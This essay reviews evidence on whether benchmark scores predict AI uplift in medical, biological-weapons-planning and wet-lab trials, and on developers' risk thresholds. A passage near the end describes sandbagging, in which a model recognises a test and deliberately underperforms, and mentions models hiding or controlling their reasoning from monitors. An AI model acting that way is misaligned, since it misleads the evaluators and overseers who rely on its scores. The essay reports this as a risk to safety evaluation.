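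Newer models might also raise b, for example by asking about symptoms that the user hasn't mentioned. If so, people could benefit much more from using them even if the models' exam scores barely changed.

Expertise doesn't completely prevent these losses. In 2026 Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to use Claude Mythos Preview on written plans, and graders noticed that the model sometimes developed users' unworkable ideas without questioning them. Anthropic also had more than a dozen specialists test the model. Several concluded that it helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that it might seem that way partly because people can't spot errors outside their own field.

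### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues also tested whether easier methods could have predicted their result. They used MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and selected 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten cases. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. For each case, the researchers then compared each model's score on the relevant questions with the accuracy of the people who had used that model.

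Models scored higher on the exam than their users did in 56 of 60 comparisons. In several, the model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. Exam scores and users' scores were largely uncorrelated.

This comparison tests whether exam scores predict which medical cases people will get right with a model's help. Some of the scores are rough because they rest on few questions, with only six on tinnitus. The trial also included only three models, too few to show whether exam scores predict which model helps people most. But it shows that a model's passing score on the exam is a poor guide to how well people will do when they use it.

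The other method replaced the participants with a model. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play a patient with no medical knowledge, who consulted one of the three models and then answered the same two questions. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right level of care 57% of the time, both better than real people did.

The simulated patients were also far more uniform than real people. For 26 of the 30 combinations of case and model, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right level of care or all chose a wrong one. For the level of care, each extra percentage point in simulated patients' accuracy on a case went with only 0.20 to 0.33 extra points for real people, depending on the model. It would have been one point if simulated patients were a perfect guide. For naming conditions, simulated patients' accuracy was unrelated to real people's.

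An evaluator can't safely replace human participants with simulated ones without checking that the two behave alike. For example, a simulated novice in a biology trial might describe a failed experiment far more clearly than a real novice would.

### Early trials of written attack plans

Some trials come closer to a dangerous task by asking people to write a plan for making or using a weapon. Experts grade the plan, but nobody carries it out.

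RAND published one of the first such studies in 2024. It had 36 participants and used models from 2023. Plans written with one model scored slightly lower than those written with the internet alone, and plans written with another scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help.

OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 in the same year, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. It gave the biologists a version that refused less. The model raised the average accuracy of answers on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 points for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant.

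These results are now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) cites the 2023 null result and argues that models had improved substantially by mid-2025.

### Anthropic's trial with novices

In 2025 Anthropic gave three groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other two also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. Every plan contained at least one critical failure.

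Anthropic tested the same models on exam-style questions, so its results show how well scores on those questions tracked the help people got from the models. The table includes Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had tested with participants in an earlier round.

| Test | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of plans, relative to internet only | 1.53 times | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
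| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 18 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Rank on VCT | Second | Third | First |

The 33 weapons questions did not distinguish Opus 4 from the other models, although people who used Opus 4 wrote much better plans. Opus 4 scored highest on VCT, but only slightly above Sonnet 3.7, and all three models had already passed the expert average. Two agentic virology evaluations matched the trial's result more closely. On one, Opus 4 scored 0.83 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.55. Some exam questions also matched it well, since Opus 4 led on three of the four parts of LAB-Bench that Anthropic used. With three models and such small groups, this evidence is suggestive at most.

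The ratio of 2.53 is uncertain. Anthropic reports averages for the internet-only and Opus 4 groups, each followed by plus or minus 13 percentage points. If that is the standard deviation among nine people in each group, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. The true ratio for Opus 4 could plausibly be above or below 2.8.

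No model could have reached the upper limit, because the internet-only group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have scored only four times as much. A ratio depends heavily on how well people do without the model, so it should always appear beside the scores.

Other developers had published little of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed a trial with human participants for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. The list evidently left out OpenAI's older GPT-4 trial.

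### Anthropic's trials with biologists

In 2026 Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure already in the scientific literature. Each biologist had 16 hours. Graders checked the protocols for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Average critical failures |
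|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a group of six who had only the internet. But even the best protocol had two critical failures.

Mythos Preview alone did about as well as biologists who used it, but five attempts are too few to show that the biologists added nothing. Similarly, the models in Zhang and colleagues' study often matched or beat the novices. People with Opus 4.6 had more failures than people with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because they had to fit their 16 hours into three days instead of four. Small changes in a trial's conditions can affect results as much as a change of model.

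In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Graders judged that no plan both owed a lot to the model and was likely to succeed. This trial had no internet-only group, so the graders had to estimate how much the model had contributed.

*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, encourages Anthropic to run more evaluations with human participants and arrange independent assessments of the risk.

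### One high score among twenty

The smallest recent trial shows how much a result can depend on one participant. Before releasing Beam, Reflection gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. There was no internet-only group.

The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the group's average would have been 1.1.

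Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. Most participants scored zero, which supports this conclusion for them because a model can't have raised their scores. But one person scored 56, and without an internet-only group, nobody can tell whether the model raised that score or the person would have done well anyway.

For a dangerous capability, rare successes matter more than the average result. If one in ten Beam users could reach such a score, a trial with ten users would include none of them 35% of the time. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes criteria for judging trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including how often users succeed.

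The two models scored almost the same on HPCT and VCT, but Kimi K3 led by about ten percentage points on MBCT and World-Class Biology, so the exams gave mixed predictions. A trial that depends on one person can't show which exams predicted better.

Refusals may also have hindered Beam's users. Beam refused 65% of high-risk requests on a separate test, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%. Those refusals would protect against someone who uses Beam as released, but a person with the weights can train a model to stop refusing.

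### What graders can tell from a plan

Partial credit can give a useless plan a fairly high score. A bread recipe that leaves out the yeast might still get 13 of 14 points. Similarly, plans written with Opus 4 averaged 63%, although every one contained a critical failure.

Counting critical failures is more informative, but a low average can still mean that few plans would work. Anthropic said it would consider a result notable if biologists averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of a possible 18. If each failure were equally likely and independent of the others, about 15% of plans at that average would have no critical failures. Biologists using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, and under the same assumptions fewer than 1% of their plans would have none.

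The marks also depend on the grader and the marking guide. Anthropic considered its 33 weapons questions unreliable because people had graded the answers, and graders of long plans have even more to disagree about. In Reflection's trial, one expert marked all the plans. The marking guide left out several important steps to keep the guide itself from being dangerous, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a plan was complete.

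Graders' scores are most useful for comparing groups within one trial. If the groups have the same task, time and marking guide, and the graders don't know who had a model, clearly higher scores in the group with the model are good evidence that it helped people write better plans. They are much weaker evidence about how many people could carry out a plan. Anthropic calls written trials substantially weaker proxies for real situations and says it is unsure how the uplift they measure translates into real uplift.

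Written tasks could overestimate or underestimate what people can do in practice with a model's help. Someone with a flawless plan may lack the materials or manual skill to follow it. But if a plan has a critical error, a person trying it in a laboratory may notice that a step has failed, describe the result to the model and correct the mistake.

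## Trials in the laboratory

To see whether AI models help people do the physical work, researchers have put novices in a laboratory, let some of them use the models, and checked what they produced. The research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest of these trials. Its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, compares scoring well on a biology benchmark to memorising a driver's manual, which doesn't necessarily predict how well someone drives.

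### Eight weeks of work

Hong and colleagues ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant methods. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without help from staff in up to 39 four-hour sessions.

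The five tasks were modelled on building a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants started with a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production, which used a harmless virus. In the last task, participants measured an amount of RNA.

Each task came with a goal but no instructions. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant, and had to work out what to use. They could try as often as they liked.

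The researchers chose the models for their scores on VCT, ProtocolQA and a set of cloning questions, so the trial directly tested whether models that do well on such exams help people in a laboratory. Participants could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The safety classifiers, which normally block hazardous requests, were off. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI models before random assignment.

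Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Its representative sat on the advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

### Results for each task

The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. Four people with models managed it, as did five without.

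| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

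A ratio above 1 means people with models did better. Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is clear on its own.

The best evidence that models helped comes from cell culture. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (p = 0.025). People with models succeeded about six days sooner on average, and typically needed three attempts instead of four. But the p-value overstates the strength of this evidence, because the researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement, and didn't adjust for testing several tasks. A strict adjustment for the four tasks after the warm-up would require a p-value below about 0.013.

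Cloning seems to have been the main obstacle for the group with models. Only four of the 14 people in that group who produced the virus also completed cloning, compared with five of nine in the internet group. Cloning was the only task on which the group with models did worse than the internet group, even though one of the three exams used to choose the models was about cloning.

Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. More people with models than without completed each step except the last one in cloning. These 21 results are not independent evidence, because someone who completes a late step has normally completed the earlier ones. Some steps also record only that a participant started a task or requested materials. The researchers therefore ran another analysis that counted only the furthest step each person reached. In that analysis, the probability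 that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

### Why the result is uncertain

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large.

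The tasks were much harder than the pilot tests had suggested. If models doubled the odds of success, the success rate would rise from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12.3%. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting that increase, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, to about 17.4%. It would have needed about 440 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting the rise to 12.3%, according to the formula the researchers used to plan it.

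The trial doesn't show that models had no effect, because so few people succeeded that a handful could have changed the result. If two more people had succeeded with models and two fewer without, the rates would have been 7.8% and 3.9%, and models would have appeared to double the success rate.

The trial does rule out a very large effect under these conditions. Four successes among 77 people give a 95% interval for the true success rate with models of about 2% to 13%, far below the 40.4% the researchers had planned for. The interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 points in favour of the group with models. The success rate with models could still be as high as 2.62 times the internet group's, because the internet group's true rate may be well below 6.6%.

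Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical analysis to get a more precise estimate. They allowed for differences in participants' skill and assumed that the effects of models on different tasks were related, so that results from tasks with many successes could improve the estimates for tasks with few. They estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

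These estimates suggest that models probably helped a little. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, and it assumes that the effects are related. That assumption is questionable if models give good advice on cell culture and bad advice on cloning.

### How close the trial came to the real task

The success rates on the three core tasks probably overstate what novices could do without a laboratory provided. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the cloning task, and didn't require participants to use the product of one task in the next. Someone working alone to build a virus from start to finish would have to obtain everything and join the stages together.

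The trial may also have understated how much models can help. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, argues in a commentary for METR (2026) that such a trial measures people's skill in using a model as well as the model's ability, and that many participants may have been slow to learn that skill. For example, 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model work out why an experiment has failed. Other companies may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

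However, neither the amount of text people exchanged with the models nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success in cell culture. This is only weak evidence against Righetti's explanation, because people who are struggling may ask for more help, which could hide a real benefit.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models lowered their opinion of how much the models helped them, while participants without models increasingly thought that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone work may teach sterile technique, or how to recognise healthy cells, better than text does.

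### What experts had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the survey. The respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The table gives their median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

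| Forecasters | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Low power can't explain these errors, because even the superforecasters' prediction of 16% is above the interval of 2% to 13% for the true rate with models.

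The virologists were furthest from the result, mainly because they expected 30% of novices to succeed with only the internet. People who have done such work for years may forget how hard it was to learn. The virologists did not expect unusually much from AI. Their medians imply that models would raise the success rate by about a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that models would double it. The virologists were a small group, and Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between groups are imprecise.

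The forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them learned the trial's results and estimated the risk again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The small change makes sense because the question also covered outbreaks caused by laboratory accidents and expert attacks, not only those caused by novices with AI. But the estimates were imprecise. In the first survey, the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen the trial's results and one another's predictions, so their closer agreement doesn't show that the new median is accurate.

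Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how different trial results would change their estimates. If a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, the median forecaster would put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7%. If 50% of novices succeeded at the core tasks, the estimate would be 1.3%. The forecasters therefore considered laboratory trials relevant to the risk, but did not expect it to rise in proportion to novices' success.

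They did not expect such a result soon. After learning the 2025 results, the median forecaster predicted that 7% of novices with models would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. In groups the size of Active Site's, 7% is five or six people, so a repeat that matched the 2026 prediction would look almost the same as the original.

### A pilot at Los Alamos

A smaller study shows in more detail how models help and hinder people doing laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1, and five had only the internet. Each person had two attempts at making bacteria produce a harmless protein, a task that takes about three days.

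On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model got through all three days, compared with one of the five without. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the model's favour about a quarter of the time. After two attempts, four people with the model and three without it had got through all three days.

When the researchers analysed the samples, they found that one person in each group had apparently completed the work without producing the protein. This left three confirmed successes with the model and two without. Counting only completed steps would have overstated success in both groups.

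Experts also helped participants who were stuck. They tried not to reveal the next step, but sometimes helped people write a better question for the model. Romero-Severson and colleagues wanted everyone to attempt as much of the work as possible. This help probably raised success rates in both groups, so the study is a poor guide to what novices could do alone.

The researchers' observations are more useful than these counts. In early tests they used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, expecting novices to prefer it to text, but participants found it distracting and mostly used text. It also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The later model, o1, largely avoided this problem, but participants said its answers were so detailed that reading them slowed the work.

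A written exam could easily miss both problems. A model can describe the right method but lack information about which machine is on the bench. An answer that would earn full marks for completeness can be too long for someone in the middle of an experiment. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest using large trials to find exactly where models help or mislead people, then turning those situations into tests for newer models.

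### More favourable results from Britain

UK AISI reached a more worrying conclusion in December 2025. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that, in the Institute's studies, people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus when they had a model as when they had only the internet. The Institute tested in a laboratory whether such plans were feasible. It also found that models were much better than experts with doctorates at helping people work out why an experiment had failed.

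These results don't necessarily conflict with Active Site's. Writing a workable plan is only part of laboratory work, and models may help people more with a particular failed experiment than with a whole series of tasks. The Institute also reported that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. That finding doesn't show how many would have succeeded without one, and in Active Site's trial more than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture. Hong and colleagues describe the earlier hands-on studies, including the Institute's, as small, short or both.

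### Lack of practice or bad advice

The usual explanation for the gap between exam scores and laboratory results is tacit knowledge. A model can describe how to handle living cells, but it can't give a beginner steady hands or the ability to recognize a healthy culture. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that lack of skill is often a greater barrier to untrained people than lack of knowledge. If they are right, models could get much better at exams without becoming much more helpful to novices.

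Others attribute the novices' failure to the models available in mid-2025. If the novices failed because the advice was wrong, better models could remove that obstacle. A written test might also detect the problem in advance if it asked for the same advice using the information a novice would give.

The results for individual tasks don't fit the tacit knowledge explanation well. Cell culture had the highest success rate of the core tasks and the clearest sign of help from models, even though it was expected to be hard for novices because people traditionally learn it from an experienced colleague. Models didn't raise the success rate for cloning, although it involves a lot of planning on a computer, where a language model should be useful.

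In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published a closer look at the cloning task, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). The team read the participants' conversations with the models and compared them with the participants' laboratory notebooks. Before starting lab work, participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied collection and a suitable method for combining them.

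The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right materials. But many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. The new analysis therefore counted what people used in their last attempt.

| Group with models | Original count | New count |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 77 | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had a workable plan | 56 | 29 |
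| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

Of the 31 people who requested materials but had no workable plan, 27 used the wrong materials and four used the right ones with the wrong method.

The new count suggests that most of the failures began in planning. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 48 did not complete the task. In the original count, 44 of these 48 had the right materials, so their failures appeared to come from work at the bench. In the new count, only 17 of the 48 had a workable plan.

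Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the other 31 might have made mistakes at the bench even with a good plan. Those 31 may also have been less able or careful than the people who planned correctly. If all 60 had had a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed cloning, or 32% of the whole group instead of 16%. That estimate is probably optimistic, and the 41% figure is itself uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 26% to 59%.

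Better cloning would also have had a limited effect on the trial's main result. Only 14 people with models produced the virus. If all of them had also completed cloning, 18% of the group would have completed all three core tasks, rather than 5.2%. That is still less than half of what the researchers had expected when they planned the trial.

Practical skill still matters, because 59% of people with a workable plan failed at cloning, and most of the group never managed virus production. The reanalysis shows that the original figures overstated how many people got far enough for practical skill to decide the result. But the new counts cover only people who had models, so we can't tell from them whether these people made more planning mistakes than they would have with the internet alone.

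Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often gave wrong answers about cloning. People with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but their requests were correct about as often, even by the looser original count. The models' fast, confident advice may have helped people start sooner without helping them find the right plan.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle poorly written questions much better. The second improvement may matter more for novices, who can easily leave out necessary information, as people often did in the medical trial.

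This is good evidence that newer models would help more with planning, and the researchers expect future trials to find more uplift. But the size of the effect depends on whether people recognise and follow the better advice, and on how many then fail at the lab work. The forecasters made their prediction of 7% for a repeat in 2026 before this reanalysis, and it may be too low. A new trial with 2026 models would test this directly.

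### People with laboratory experience

The same model might help an experienced biologist much more than a novice, or hardly at all if the biologist already knows what to do. No published laboratory trial appears to have compared experienced biologists working with and without a model.

Active Site's data can't fill this gap. In cell culture, participants with more biology experience did not benefit noticeably more or less from models, but nearly all participants were near the bottom of the experience scale, and the average score was about five out of 30. Because of this extreme range restriction, the lack of a relationship among these participants is weak evidence about researchers with years of practice.

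Trials with experts would be harder to run. According to METR, experts are more difficult to recruit, and researchers would need a way to judge success at original work, which has no established procedure to compare it with. Hazardous research also requires stricter oversight. Righetti recommends starting pilot studies now, and Active Site says its methods could be extended to doctoral students.

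## What a score can rule in or rule out

Developers have to decide how to release a model long before anyone could finish a laboratory trial with it. According to Luca Righetti's commentary for METR, they typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. Four new leading models appeared while Active Site was running its trial. Exam scores are available in time, but their usefulness for the decision depends on how often they overstate or understate a model's dangerous capability.

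### What a flag tells an evaluator

Suppose an evaluator sets a pass mark on an exam and flags every model that reaches it as possibly dangerous. The exam's sensitivity is the share of dangerous models it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless models it does not flag. The base rate is the share of all models that are dangerous.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 10% are dangerous. The exam flags 95% of the dangerous models (its sensitivity) and 60% of the rest, so its specificity is 40%.

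| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 540 | 15% |
| Not flagged | 5 | 360 | 1.4% |

This exam is much better at ruling danger out than at ruling it in. It flags nearly every dangerous model, but harmless models are nine times as common and account for 540 of the 635 flags. A flag therefore raises the probability that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 15%, while the absence of a flag lowers it to about 1%.

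The chance that an unflagged model is dangerous also depends on the base rate. If half the models were dangerous, that chance would be 11% with the same exam and pass mark.

Raising the pass mark makes a flag stronger evidence of danger, but it also raises the chance that an unflagged model is dangerous. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, and a higher mark flagged 70% of those and 20% of the harmless ones. A flagged model would then be dangerous 28% of the time and an unflagged one 4% of the time.

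These figures are invented. Nobody can calculate the sensitivity of a real exam on dangerous biology, because that would require a set of models already known to be dangerous.

### When a low score is an all-clear

The imaginary exam flags many harmless models because knowledge is necessary for the task but not sufficient. If making a pathogen requires certain knowledge, a model without it can't do the task, but a model that has it may still lack everything else the task requires. This is why Ho and Berg trust low scores more than high ones.

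The argument fails if the knowledge a model lacks can come from elsewhere. A virologist who could answer every question on VCT might want a model only for its programming, so a low virology score wouldn't indicate how much it could help. The GTG-1002 attackers similarly made up for Claude's mistakes themselves. A model can also look up facts that it didn't learn in training, and anyone who has its weights can train it further.

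The necessary knowledge therefore has to be missing from the model, the user and everything else the user can consult. This is fairly plausible for novices, at least with VCT, since a web search can't answer its questions. It is much less plausible for experts. So an exam could show that a model is of little use to novices but leave open whether it would help a state weapons programme.

Scoring below the average expert is also not enough to rule out dangerous capability, because a model that is right half as often as a virologist may still know things that a novice needs.

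### Why exams stopped giving all-clears

Developers used to rely on this argument. Righetti writes that companies could point to models' below-expert scores on biology benchmarks to help rule out risks, but that models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks. As a result, according to Righetti, many benchmarks were no longer enough on their own to clearly rule out risk in 2025.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 treats a VCT score as notable if it reaches the experts' average of 0.221. The latest models score more than double that. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, its predecessor Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55. If an exam flags every leading model, a developer learns nothing about any of them from the flag. In the example, if all 1,000 models were flagged, 10% of the flagged models would be dangerous, which is the base rate.

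A higher pass mark wouldn't easily solve the problem. No study shows what VCT score corresponds to a real ability to help someone make a pathogen, so any new mark would be arbitrary. The leading models' scores are also too close together for a pass mark to separate them reliably. Anthropic recently updated its version of the test to suit newer models. On the old version, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56, but their order was reversed on the new one. A mark of 0.57 would have flagged only Opus 5 of these two models on the old version, and only Mythos 5 on the new one. Anthropic considers the differences between versions too small to matter.

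Saturation also makes exams worse value for money. Righetti estimates that VCT cost $0.4 million to create and LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million. If much of a benchmark's value lies in showing that models don't beat experts, most of that value disappears within months.

Exams can still help rule out danger from weaker models, such as small ones or ones trained on filtered data. But those are rarely the models people worry about most.

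### False all-clears

A dangerous model can get a low score if evaluators don't draw out its best performance, for example because they use the wrong settings, a short time limit or poor tools. Meta tried several sets of instructions on its Code World Model and reported the best results. On written biology questions, the model did best with no standing instructions. In the hacking tests, Meta gave each model only two basic tools, and it acknowledges that this may have understated what the models could do.

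Refusals can also look like inability. Meta noticed that gpt-oss-120b, one of the other models it tested, sometimes described how to solve a hacking puzzle without doing it. That model solved none of the hard puzzles, while the other three models each solved one in eight. To avoid this problem, Anthropic runs many of its biology tests on a "helpful-only" version of each model, which lacks the usual training to refuse. Even that version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks, though Anthropic believes this didn't significantly affect its conclusions.

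A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. If it can detect a test, and its training has given it some reason to avoid the consequences of a high score, it could choose wrong answers to questions it can answer correctly. Its score would look just like that of a model that couldn't answer them.

If a fifth of the dangerous models in the example underperformed enough to avoid a flag, the exam would miss 24 of the 100 dangerous models instead of five. The chance that an unflagged model was dangerous would rise from about 1% to 6%. That chance could be higher for the most capable models, which are probably better at recognising tests.

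Evaluators can look for sandbagging in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company found no instances. But the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how well people could monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

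This matters little for VCT at present, because the leading models pass the mark anyway. It matters more for higher danger thresholds, which developers still conclude their models don't reach.

### What developers now conclude

Developers' safety frameworks set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" whose absence is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons. Both definitions cover only weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

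OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, High biological capability meant giving novices meaningful help to create known threats, while Critical included helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

| Model | Date of assessment | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Code World Model | May 2026 | "Moderate" risk | "Moderate" risk |
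| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Treated as CB-1, not CB-2 | No comparable rating |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Not CB-2 | No comparable rating |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | High | Critical |

Exam-style questions now play a small part in Anthropic's decisions. The Mythos 5.1 assessment uses VCT only as evidence about CB-1, alongside two long agentic virology tasks and a test of whether the model can design DNA sequences that evade order screening. Anthropic plans to drop the screening test because it doubts that the results show whether the designs would work. It concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross" CB-1, and it had already decided to treat such models as if they did.

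The evidence on CB-2 is different. It includes a task in modelling and designing biological sequences, which 57 people also attempted for comparison, and sessions in which specialists tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help. The biology specialists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2 out of 4 for usefulness, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. No specialist has yet given any model the top mark, which means the insight of a world-leading expert. Anthropic also cites weaknesses that an exam could easily miss, such as poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

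Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 bases its conclusion largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had called the same decision about Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for previous models.

Anthropic had teams write research plans with help from Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, excerpts the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, but no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the CB-2 threshold, but complains that Anthropic hasn't explained what result would have crossed it.

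OpenAI also combines exams with other tests. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists an open-ended version of ProtocolQA and a set of virology troubleshooting questions alongside tasks such as predicting what a protein will do. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the biological evaluations for High from those for Critical. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the resulting ratings for both GPT-6.2 models.

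Some of OpenAI's newer tests are less like exams. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 results that seven academics have not yet made public, so the model can't have memorised the answers. In another, the model completes as much as it can of a simulated laboratory workflow on harmless organisms.

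In cybersecurity, OpenAI had more direct evidence. InfoQ reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical and that, in expert-led tests, it found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and an operating system and built working attacks on them. An evaluator can rule a capability in by watching a model use it, but not from correct answers about hacking, however many the model gives.

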